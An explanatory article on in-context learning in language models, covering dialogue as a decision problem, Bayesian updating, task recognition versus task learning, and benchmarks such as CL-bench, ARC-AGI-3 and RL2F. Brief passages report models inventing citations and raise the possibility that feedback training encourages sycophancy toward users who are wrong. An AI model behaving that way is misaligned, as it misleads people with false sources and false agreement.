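# How large language models learn actions and goals from dialogue, and how they weigh new information against pretraining

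## What does it mean for a language model to learn from a conversation?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far. Software generates a reply by repeatedly drawing one token from this distribution, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again.

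The model's weights and its context determine the distribution. The weights are numbers inside the model that are set during training and stay fixed during a conversation. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output, including instructions, dialogue and feedback. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that a developer needs only two additions to turn such a predictor into a conversation partner: an opening text that sets the scene and software that alternates the user's words with the model's. The context then grows with every turn.

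Shanahan and colleagues also illustrate the effect of fixed weights with a model whose weights were frozen before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which has no access to websites or the date. Asked for the current champions, it may well name France, the 2018 winners. If a user types in the newer result, the model's next answer will probably be Argentina. But its weights haven't changed, so in a new conversation without that text, it may well name France again.

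When a language model learns from a conversation, the context changes its behaviour but not its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, though it is less clear whether it deserves the word "learning". *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for any case in which earlier parts of a sequence help a model to predict or act later on, including following an instruction or working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Lampinen and colleagues admit that so broad a definition can make the term look empty. They argue that a model which meets a truly new definition, and then answers questions correctly with it, has learned something in the ordinary sense, and that simpler cases differ from this one by degrees. That seems right, but almost any text in the context changes the output somehow, so it matters more how new the information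 was, what form it came in, and how far the model can apply it beyond the original case.

### A dialogue as a decision problem

Suppose a model plays a text game. Its character stands in a flooded cellar next to an unfamiliar machine with a valve and two levers, A and B. A partner who has used the machine before is there to answer questions. The model can type a command ("pull lever A") or a message to the partner ("which lever starts it?"), and the game or the partner responds in words.

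Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that lead to good outcomes, has standard terms for this. The state is everything that is true in the game at a given moment: the valve is shut, the water is knee-high, lever B drives the pump. An action is anything the player does, and an observation is the text the game returns. The reward is a number that measures how good an outcome was, here perhaps 1 for a dry cellar and 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule, explicit or implicit, that maps what the player has observed to the next action.

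The player never sees the state itself. The screen mentions two levers but not what each one drives. Theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *TextWorld* (2018), a learning environment for text games, defines it by its states, commands, observations and rewards, the probabilities for how each command changes the state, the probabilities for what the player reads afterwards, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since one observation does not reveal the state, a good policy has to draw on the history. The screen shows "You see two levers" both before and after the partner's explanation, so the player needs a record of the explanation to tell the two moments apart, and a language model with no other memory has that record only in its context.

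Conversation can be described in the same way. The partner's utterances are observations, the model's replies and commands are actions, and the hidden part of the state includes what the partner knows and wants. The idea is older than large language models. *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013) treated the user's intentions as hidden states in a spoken dialogue system, because systems that assumed a fully visible state got worse quickly as uncertainty about those intentions grew.

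Current benchmarks for AI agents keep this framing. *AcCoRD* (2026), which tests agents on users with changing preferences, calls it an established paradigm and treats messages from the user as observations and messages to the user as actions. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test built on customer records, the agent sees the dialogue and the results of its tools but never the user's private instruction, and there is no intermediate reward. The hidden part can also be knowledge, such as the solution to a problem. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) give the solution to a teacher model and let a student model see only the conversation.

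Conversation adds a difficulty, because a model can work out how to fix a problem and still fail to guide another person through the fix. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets up a telephone-support task in which the agent can look up the customer's account but only the simulated customer can switch off airplane mode. The state combines the company's database, the phone's settings and the conversation log, and the reward depends on whether the phone works at the end. The models tested succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide the customer than when they could operate every tool themselves.

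The partner in the cellar can supply facts, how-to knowledge, and goals. "The valve is shut" is a fact. "Open the valve, wait for the gauge to settle, then pull lever B" is how-to knowledge, which covers what actions do and the order in which to take them. "I need the water up in the roof tank" gives a goal. In the decision problem, the fact concerns the current state, the how-to knowledge concerns how actions change that state, and the goal concerns the reward. A model that learns one of these may still fail to learn the others, so it could run the pump correctly but send the water to the wrong place.

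People also leave much of this unsaid. "The plants on the roof are dying" contains no request, but it suggests fairly clearly that the speaker's goal involves the tank. Working out what a person wants from what they say and do is called goal inference. It often has to happen alongside the other two, since a single remark such as "not A, that one empties the tank" describes what a lever does and also hints at what the speaker wants.

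### Changing the context or changing the weights

In most reinforcement learning, an agent tries an action and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make rewarded actions more probable. A developer could train a model this way on ten thousand cellar games, and it would end up pulling lever B without being told how the machine works. If the partner instead explains the machine once, the model pulls lever B for the rest of the session, but its weights don't change.

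Both models behave the same way until someone rewires the machine. The trained model then has the wrong habit in its weights, and it needs either more training or a context strong enough to override the habit. The model that relied on the explanation needs a new explanation, which it would need in any new conversation anyway. Lampinen and colleagues add that models generalise differently from what is in the context and from what is in the weights, so a result about one kind of learning may not hold for the other.

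The two can also work together. Training can make a model better at using its context, which is what Klissarov and colleagues aim at when they train on teacher-student dialogues. And the context can itself hold a record of past actions and rewards, from which a model may improve by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. This is in-context reinforcement learning, and its simplest test is the bandit, a repeated choice among a few options whose average rewards are unknown at the start, scored by regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best option every time. (In bandit research "context" has another meaning, the side information that comes with each choice, and Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, speak of "in-prompt" learning to avoid the clash.)

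### Bayes' rule as a yardstick

A language model's training makes some answers more probable than others before its conversation partner says anything. These initial probabilities are the model's prior. At least in simple cases, we can calculate exactly how far new information should shift them.

Suppose the model starts at 19 to 1 that lever A is the right one, a probability of 95%. Perhaps A is the larger lever, and in most of the training text the larger lever starts the machine. The partner now reads out a faulty indicator that points to the correct lever three times in four. It points to B. Such a reading has a probability of 3/4 if B is right and 1/4 if A is right, so it is three times likelier if B is right. Bayes' rule, written for odds, is

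$$\text{new odds on A} = \text{old odds on A} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{A is right})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{B is right})}$$

and each reading in favour of B therefore divides the odds on A by three.

| Readings that point to B | Odds on A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.7 to 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.23 to 1 | 19% |

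A is still the better bet after two readings against it, but not after three. A player who switches to B after the first reading has updated too much, as if the indicator were far more reliable than it is. Treating one reading as 30 times more likely under B, for example, would take the odds on A from 19 to 1 down to 0.63 to 1. A player who treats each reading as only 1.5 times more likely under B updates too little. After three readings, that player would still put the odds on A at 5.6 to 1 and keep pulling the wrong lever.

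The same calculation shows how hard it is to judge a model's updating by its choices alone. A model that began at 100 to 1 on A and updated perfectly would be at 3.7 to 1 after three readings, and it too would pull A. An experimenter can't distinguish it from a model that updates too little without also measuring where the model started. The three readings also count as three pieces of evidence only if they are independent, so a partner who repeats one reading three times has supplied one piece. In most real conversations nobody states how reliable a remark is, so the factor of three would be a judgement, and reasonable people could choose different values.

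In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to people instead of levers, treating the type of user as the hidden variable, for instance a student's learning style. Their ideal agent keeps a probability $b(u)$ for each type $u$. After each user reply, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a user of that type would have replied that way, then rescales the results to sum to one. It rates an action $a$ by its expected reward, $\sum_u b(u)\,R(a \mid u)$, where $R(a \mid u)$ is the reward for taking that action with a user of type $u$.

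The most likely option therefore isn't always the one to act on. If pulling the wrong lever bursts a pipe, a player who puts the odds at 2.1 to 1 in favor of A might do best to pull neither and ask for another reading. Wan and colleagues assume that the user's type stays the same throughout the conversation. If the user changes their mind halfway through, that assumption fails, and their earlier remarks should count for less.

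### Recognising a task or learning one

In-context learning drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the model on tasks given in plain text, without adjusting any weights. In the zero-shot condition the model got only an instruction, in the one-shot condition an instruction and one worked example, and in the few-shot condition as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token context, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

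The examples in a general-knowledge quiz do not contain the answers to the test questions, so it is odd to say that a model learns from them. Brown and colleagues saw this problem and left open whether the model learned new tasks "from scratch" or recognised tasks from its training, and they expected the answer to vary by task. The ability to translate had to come from training, since a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach French, but using a made-up word after a single definition looked more like learning something new.

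A mathematical account of recognition came a year later. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from a prompt which states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In their account each training document has a hidden concept behind it, such as the typical shape of a short biography, and predicting text well requires inferring that concept. A prompt sets off the same inference:

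$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model averages the predictions of all concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each of them. Each further example multiplies the odds against the wrong concepts, much as each indicator reading did with lever A. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept eventually dominates the average, provided each example carries enough information to outweigh the fact that a list of unrelated examples looks unlike ordinary text. The proof covers an idealised training distribution and assumes that the right concept was already among those that generated the training text. It therefore explains how a model could select a task, but not how it could acquire one that was absent from its training.

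Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar view using different mathematics. They found that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning consists mostly of identifying the task. However, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that real models violate a condition every Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. The learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing each possible next example, weighted by how likely it considers that example. This is a good reason to use Bayes' rule as a standard of comparison and to be wary of it as a description of what happens inside a model.

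Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 worked examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with random labels in place of the correct ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, whereas it should have collapsed if the models had been learning the task from the examples. Swapping the example sentences for unrelated text lowered accuracy more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, which suggests that the examples served largely to show what kind of text and what kind of answer to expect.

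Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning strictly means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but did if it also includes adapting to the format and to the range of possible answers. There were also exceptions to the average results. On one set of financial news, the random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, addressed the dispute by measuring two abilities separately. They distinguish task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned in training, from task learning, in which it picks up a link between inputs and labels that training did not contain. When the labels are random, the model can rely only on task recognition. To isolate task learning, they removed all description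 of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for each prompt, so that "positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next.

Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even a GPT-3 version with 350 million weights beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. Small models did poorly with arbitrary labels, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model was as accurate with arbitrary labels as with true ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

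So Min and colleagues' result depended partly on the models and the number of examples they used. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) likewise found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt. They also found that models can learn truly new tasks from the prompt but have trouble fully overcoming preferences acquired in training. These models are several generations old and their scores are out of date, but the distinction still matters for designing tests. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a more recent theoretical analysis, concludes that tests with few examples mainly measure whether a model identifies the right family of tasks, and that testing learning within that family takes more examples.

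The line between task recognition and task learning is not perfectly sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that masters arbitrary labels may be matching the pattern to a concept it already had, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. In the cellar example, a model that opens the valve before it pulls lever B may have followed the partner's explanation, or it may have opened the valve first anyway, based on the many pumps described in its training text.

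## How can a test tell learning from recall?

Suppose a model drains the cellar in eight games out of ten after its partner explains the machine, and in five out of ten without the explanation. The explanation evidently helped, but the two scores don't show how. The model may have learned how this machine works, or it may only have recognised a familiar task, in which case any chat about pumps would have helped as much. Researchers can distinguish these cases in several ways, and a good test combines more than one.

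### Five controls

A prior-only condition is a control run in which the model gets the task but none of the new information. In the example above, the model won five out of ten games in this condition. Without that run, an experimenter would credit the explanation with all eight wins, including those the model would have had anyway. However, the control does not rule out that the explanation only reminded the model of something it already knew, because removing the explanation also removes the reminder. A stricter control replaces the explanation with one about a different machine, using the same length and similar vocabulary. If the model still wins eight games, the content of the original explanation made no difference.

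A test can rule out direct recall by asking about invented things, such as a machine that exists only in the test, because the training text can't have described them. Documents that appeared after a model's training ended also work, but later models may train on them. Invented things tend to resemble real ones, so a model can still get a fair number of answers right by analogy, for example by assuming that a made-up pump has valves or that a made-up legal code punishes theft.

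Rules that contradict common knowledge also prevent a model from answering by analogy. If the pump runs only while the valve is shut, what the model knows about ordinary pumps points to the wrong action, so consistently right answers have to come from the explanation. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the rule, or understood it and fallen back on its prior. However, if every rule simply reverses common knowledge, a model can do well by always choosing the opposite of what it expects, so some rules should stay ordinary.

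Another control is to change the surface details while keeping the rule. The experimenter renames the levers, moves the valve to another wall and rewrites the description of the room, but the machine works as before. A model that only copies the words "pull lever B" now fails. Pan and colleagues did something similar when they reassigned their arbitrary labels for every prompt.

Tests that run over many attempts need a gain score, which compares an agent that keeps its history with an otherwise identical agent that starts afresh each time. Suppose the agent with memory improves from 40% to 70% over a series of games, while the one without improves from 40% to 60% on the same games. The later games were probably easier, and only 10 of the first agent's 30 points of improvement came from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* makes this comparison on tasks that share a hidden structure, such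 as an opponent's strategy, which only an agent with memory can discover.

### CL-bench

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench, which applies several of these controls on a large scale. Experts wrote 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics. A context is reading material such as a product manual, a set of laws or a table of measurements, and a rubric is a yes-or-no question about the model's answer. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The input averages about 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000. About half of the tasks come in sequence over several turns and depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

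The experts used three methods to keep models from answering from recall. They invented some material, including a fictional country's legal system with its own precedents. They altered real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition or a historical event, so that a model relying on its training would get the answer wrong. They also used niche or very recent documents, which is the weakest method because an obscure manual may still be in some model's training text.

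| Category | What the context supplies | Tasks | Rubrics per task | Solved by GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as a new financial instrument | 663 | 16.7 | 25% | 18% |
| Rule system application | A formal system, such as a new game or programming language | 566 | 14.6 | 24% | 17% |
| Procedural task execution | Manuals and workflows | 471 | 20.1 | 24% | 19% |
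| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data that follow an unstated law, or a simulated environment | 199 | 13.7 | 18% | 12% |

The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. When Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts, it solved 0.9%. They conclude that the tasks depend almost entirely on the context.

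The most recent leaderboard figures date from 24 May 2026, when The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark scores, listed GPT-5.4 first with 27.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro eighth of 36 with 20.8%. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems could do at the end of 2026. Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*, the project's public code page, links to the full set of tasks and rubrics, and later models may have trained on them. Each new model would therefore need its own run without contexts before its score could count as evidence of learning.

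### The all-or-nothing rule

CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer passes every one of its rubrics, of which there are 16.6 on average. If an answer passes each rubric with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes all $n$ of them with probability

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,n}$$

With $n = 16.6$ requirements per task, a model that meets 92% of them solves about 25% of the tasks. At 90% it solves about 17%, which is also the average of the ten models. A model can therefore have a low solving rate even if it absorbed most of what it read.

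A solving rate of 23.7% is also compatible with a model that absorbed little. Failures in real answers probably cluster, because a model that misreads the central rule will get many details wrong at once. If every task had the same number of requirements, a model with this solving rate could have met anywhere from 24% of all requirements (every one in the solved tasks and none in the rest) to about 95% (all but one in each failed task).

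The rule also affects the run without contexts. Under the same assumption of independence, a model that met about 75% of the requirements through general knowledge and good guessing would solve only 0.9% of the tasks, the same as GPT-5.1's score in that run. GPT-5.1 probably met a much smaller share of the requirements, since many rubrics cover details that appear only in the context. Still, the 0.9% shows only that prior knowledge is hardly ever enough for a complete answer, not that it contributes almost nothing. Comparing the share of rubrics passed with and without the context would measure learning more directly.

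One published failure shows how the rule discards partial success. The context is documentation for a drone delivery service's software, and the user asks to fly hazardous goods out in gusty wind using an override command that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out a mandatory airspace request and never filled in the drone's number or destination. The response passed two of four rubrics and scored zero, the same as an empty reply. *ContextGuard* (2026), a study of how models can audit their own answers, describes this as a general pattern in which a model follows the main line of reasoning but misses a few scattered requirements.

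Still, formatting errors, which have little to do with whether the model learned the material, can't account for most of the failures. Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and an answer could fall under several types. GPT-5.1 broke formatting instructions in 35% of its failures, ignored something in the context in 55%, and misapplied something in 62%.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a test with the same scoring rule and messier material such as months of bank statements, found that repeated attempts soon stopped adding newly solved tasks. If failures were independent slips, a model that solves a quarter of the tasks on the first try would solve nearly all of them at least once in ten tries. The share of tasks solved on every attempt also fell steeply with more attempts. Some tasks therefore seem to be beyond the models, and the models solve others only some of the time. *CL-bench Life*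 also reports scores under a relaxed rule that accepts an answer once it passes a chosen share of the rubrics, which helps to separate near misses from complete failures.

The differences between categories are more informative than the overall solving rate. The models did worst on empirical discovery and, on average, best on procedural tasks, even though the all-or-nothing rule should favour empirical discovery, whose tasks have the fewest rubrics. A model that passed each rubric 92% of the time would solve about 32% of the empirical tasks and 19% of the procedural ones. Working out a law from data therefore seems harder for the models than applying a written one, though input length may explain part of the gap. Empirical inputs are about twice as long as procedural ones, and the models' solving rates fell as inputs grew.

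The grading also adds some error. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, including its own, and other models and human checkers agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time. But with an average of 16.6 rubrics per task, even a grader that wrongly rejects one satisfied rubric in a hundred would fail about 15% of perfect answers.

A solving rate also combines two abilities, taking in new knowledge and using it. *CLBench-V*, a related benchmark with images, scores them separately. Of the six models tested, the best at learning new knowledge was not the best at applying new information.

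### ARC-AGI-3

CL-bench gives the model everything it needs in writing, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games, comes with no instructions. The player sees a board of coloured cells and has to learn by playing what the actions do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games assume only very basic notions, such as what an object is, so knowledge from books should be of little direct help.

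ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisation set a human baseline for its test. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needs to work out the rules. The baseline is fairly demanding because each median excludes people who gave up on that level.

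The scores rose within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026, GPT-6 at 99.95% in early September and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%) come close. Smaller models remain far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

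These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its history and carries out its actions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other, whose best result at any setting was 99.9%. With reasoning switched off, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

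The weights and the games were the same in both cases, so the gap comes from what the model could carry over from earlier moves. The gap is a rough gain score, though the standard harness leaves the model some memory. It is good evidence that the model learns during play, because a model that recognised the games from training would depend much less on its record of earlier moves.

GPT-6 Astra's notes support this reading, since they contain a shorthand for the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of planned moves. With the fuller harness and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

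The main objection to ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning is that it also tests vision. A player who misreads the board can't infer the rules from it, so a score of 2.82% may reflect poor vision, poor learning or both. A version of the same games with the board described in words would help separate the two. The objection applies only to low scores, since a model that completes nearly every level evidently sees the board well enough. GPT-6 Astra's weaker result in the standard harness can't be due mainly to poor vision, because better record-keeping nearly removed the shortfall.

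ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most real situations. They also have no partner who explains, corrects or wants anything, so a high score shows that a model can learn rules and goals from its own actions, but not how well it learns from dialogue.

### How long findings last

A rise from under 1% to nearly 100% within a year makes it unclear how far to trust older results about what models can't do. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over model release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

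By that measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, about 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. In one case from 2023, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, whereas recent models rarely invent citations.

The findings that no longer held were mostly failures of ability. Some directly concerned the use of context, such as missing a fact in the middle of a long text or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Models still had trouble with instructions spread over several turns, but less than before. The findings that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement, such as models favouring their own output when they grade text.

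An old report that a model failed to learn something from its context is therefore weak evidence about current models. Reports of success should hold up better, since newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, though GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1 on CL-bench. Findings about what a model tends to do when it has a choice are more likely to last, but they also need to be retested on current models. The 50 findings were famous ones rather than a random sample. The verdicts describe a trend across models, so a failure judged expired can still be strong in a particular model, perhaps a small one of the kind that scores 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

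A recent publication date does little to ensure that a study tested a recent model. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, cites an April 2026 journal article reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All of the AI answers in that article came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

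## Can a model learn how to do something from being told or corrected?

The partner in the cellar can tell the player what to do beforehand ("open the valve, then pull lever B") or correct a mistake afterward ("too early, the gauge hadn't settled"). The correction is language feedback, a comment in ordinary words on what the model has just done. It is harder to use than an instruction because the model has to work out which step the comment is about and change only that step.

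### Teaching robots by chat

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people who were neither engineers nor researchers to teach robots by typing. The experiment covered 78 tasks and five kinds of robot, mostly in simulation. After each message, Google's language model PaLM 2 wrote a few lines of code that described what the robot should achieve, such as a small distance between its gripper and an apple. A separate controller worked out the movements. The user watched the robot and could type up to seven comments before the session counted as a failure.

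On the 27 held-out test tasks, 39.4% of sessions with the original PaLM 2 succeeded, and more than half of those successes came after the first instruction had failed. But users rated only 18% of its later replies as correct responses to what they had just typed.

Liang and colleagues then trained the model on 299 successful sessions. One version, LMPC-Rollouts, learned to predict the rest of a session, including the user's next comments. During a new session it generated eight possible continuations, picked the one that reached success in the fewest turns, and sent the robot the first piece of code from it. Engineers call this way of choosing actions model predictive control. Another version, LMPC-Skip, learned to predict the final working code directly. Users did not know which model they were teaching.

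| Model | Success on first instruction | Success after further messages | Total | Share of first-turn failures later rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 27% |
| PaLM 2 with similar past sessions in its context | 27.9% | 24.0% | 51.9% | 33% |
| LMPC-Skip | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 48% |

The last column shows the later successes as a share of the sessions that were still open after the first turn. Training on final answers did little to improve the model's use of corrections by this measure, while training on whole conversations nearly doubled the share. Training on whole conversations also had the advantage on two kinds of robot that Liang and colleagues had left out of the training data, where LMPC-Rollouts improved on the original model by 31.5 percentage points and LMPC-Skip by 18.6.

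It is less clear what the users' messages contributed. Some users broke a hard task into easy steps, so a late success may only mean that the model could follow simpler instructions. A comment like "a bit further left" also tells the robot what the user wants rather than how to do it. No user just typed "try again", so the experiment can't show how many of the rescued sessions needed the correction rather than just another attempt.

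### Working out what actions do

*Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes PSALM, a system that learned without a human teacher. PSALM started with the names of the actions and the terms for describing the world, but none of the rules. It had to discover what each action requires and what it changes by trying it out. It worked in seven simulated worlds, including a bar where a robot mixes cocktails and a garage where it changes tyres.

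In PSALM, a language model proposes a sequence of actions, and a simulator carries them out until one fails. The simulator then returns an error message identifying a condition the action did not meet. The language model and a simple parser (a program that extracts rules from the simulator's output) both use the result to propose rules, which PSALM stores. A conventional planning program then looks for a plan that would reach the goal if those rules were true. If the plan fails, the process repeats.

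The memory keeps a degree of belief $p$ for each proposed rule. A new proposal starts at 1, and in each later round

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,x$$

where $x$ is 1 if the model proposes the rule again and 0 if it does not. A wrong guess that the model makes once and never repeats falls to 80%, 64% and 51% in the next three rounds, and to about 11% after ten. Rules that the parser reads directly from the simulator's output do not decay. This is cruder than Bayes' rule, since it ignores how strongly a given result counts against a guess, but it lets mistakes fade.

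After learning from a single task in each world, PSALM solved all 20 of that world's tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing plans directly, solved 36% on average. That comparison mostly shows how useful a planning program is. Comparing PSALM with a prior-only condition is a better measure of learning. In that condition, GPT-4 Turbo guessed the rules without trying anything and got between 41% and 70% of them right, depending on the world, while PSALM got 100%.

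The language model accounts for only part of the difference. The system still recovered every rule when Zhu and colleagues removed either the model's rule proposals or the parser, and having both mainly saved steps. The error messages mattered far more. Without them, the language model had to infer a rule only from the fact that an action had failed, and it managed this only in very simple worlds, in one case with seven times as many steps. So the models of 2024 could turn a stated correction into a general rule, but had much more trouble finding the rule when nobody stated it. Guesses based on the actions' names slowed the full system down, because it needed extra attempts to discard the wrong guesses.

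### Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback

Liang and colleagues had found that a model can get better at using corrections through training. In February 2026 Klissarov and colleagues made this the whole aim of a method, Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, or RL2F. It turns any problem with a checkable answer into a lesson:

1. A student model reads the problem and answers it.
2. A program checks the answer. A correct answer ends the dialogue and earns a reward of 1.
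3. After a wrong answer, a teacher model reads the conversation together with the reference solution or the results of software tests. It writes a hint, under instructions not to give the answer away.
4. The student tries again with the conversation so far in its context. If it reaches the maximum number of turns without a correct answer, the reward is 0.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make successful dialogues more probable.

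The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage is that it has information the student lacks. The weights change only between training dialogues, so any improvement from one turn to the next is still in-context learning.

Before training any models, Klissarov and colleagues tested three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, all from 2025, with this kind of teacher. They used HardMath2 (graduate-level applied mathematics), ARC-AGI (coloured-grid puzzles that predate the games of ARC-AGI-3), Codeforces (competitive programming) and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Cumulative accuracy, the share of problems solved by a given turn, rose with more turns, but all four models left many problems unsolved. On HardMath2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started almost level, but GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro after feedback.

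A teacher who can see the solution might reveal it in a hint. To check for this, Klissarov and colleagues searched every hint for the answer and had a second language model judge whether the hint revealed the solution. The two checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average, far too few to explain the differences between models.

They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems only. With a teacher, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. Another copy, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with one attempt per problem and no dialogue, improved only slightly at using feedback. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, both kinds of training raised first-attempt accuracy by about the same amount, but only RL2F gave a lead that grew with each turn of feedback.

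Some of the skill carried over to other subjects:

| Test | Teacher present | Gemini 2.5 Flash | After single-turn training | After RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Yes | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | Yes | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | Yes | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Maze navigation | No | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Only Connect Wall (sorting words into groups) | No | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
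| Poker | No | 36.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Wordle | No | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Aider (code editing) | No | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The transfer is real but uneven. Linguini accounts for two thirds of the total gain on the tests with a teacher. The gains in Poker and Wordle are about two points, and Klissarov and colleagues give no margins of error, so these could be noise. Results on code are mixed, with a gain on Codeforces and a loss on Aider. The large improvements in mazes and word sorting are more interesting, because those tests have no teacher and the model only sees how the environment responds to its moves.

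The dialogues suggest that the trained model improved partly because it changes its approach more readily when corrected, which Klissarov and colleagues call "in-context plasticity". In one HardMath2 problem, both the original and the trained model wrongly assumed that the solution of an equation shrinks to zero, and the teacher pointed to that assumption. The original model gave the same answer two more times, the last time without any reasoning. The trained model dropped the assumption, tried a solution that settles at some other value, and got it right on the third attempt.

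Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the training behind this plasticity may also encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, but they did not test this. The teacher in these dialogues always had the solution or the test results, so the student had little reason to learn when to reject a correction. A simple test would be to use a teacher who is sometimes wrong.

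### Social Meta-Learning and asking for help

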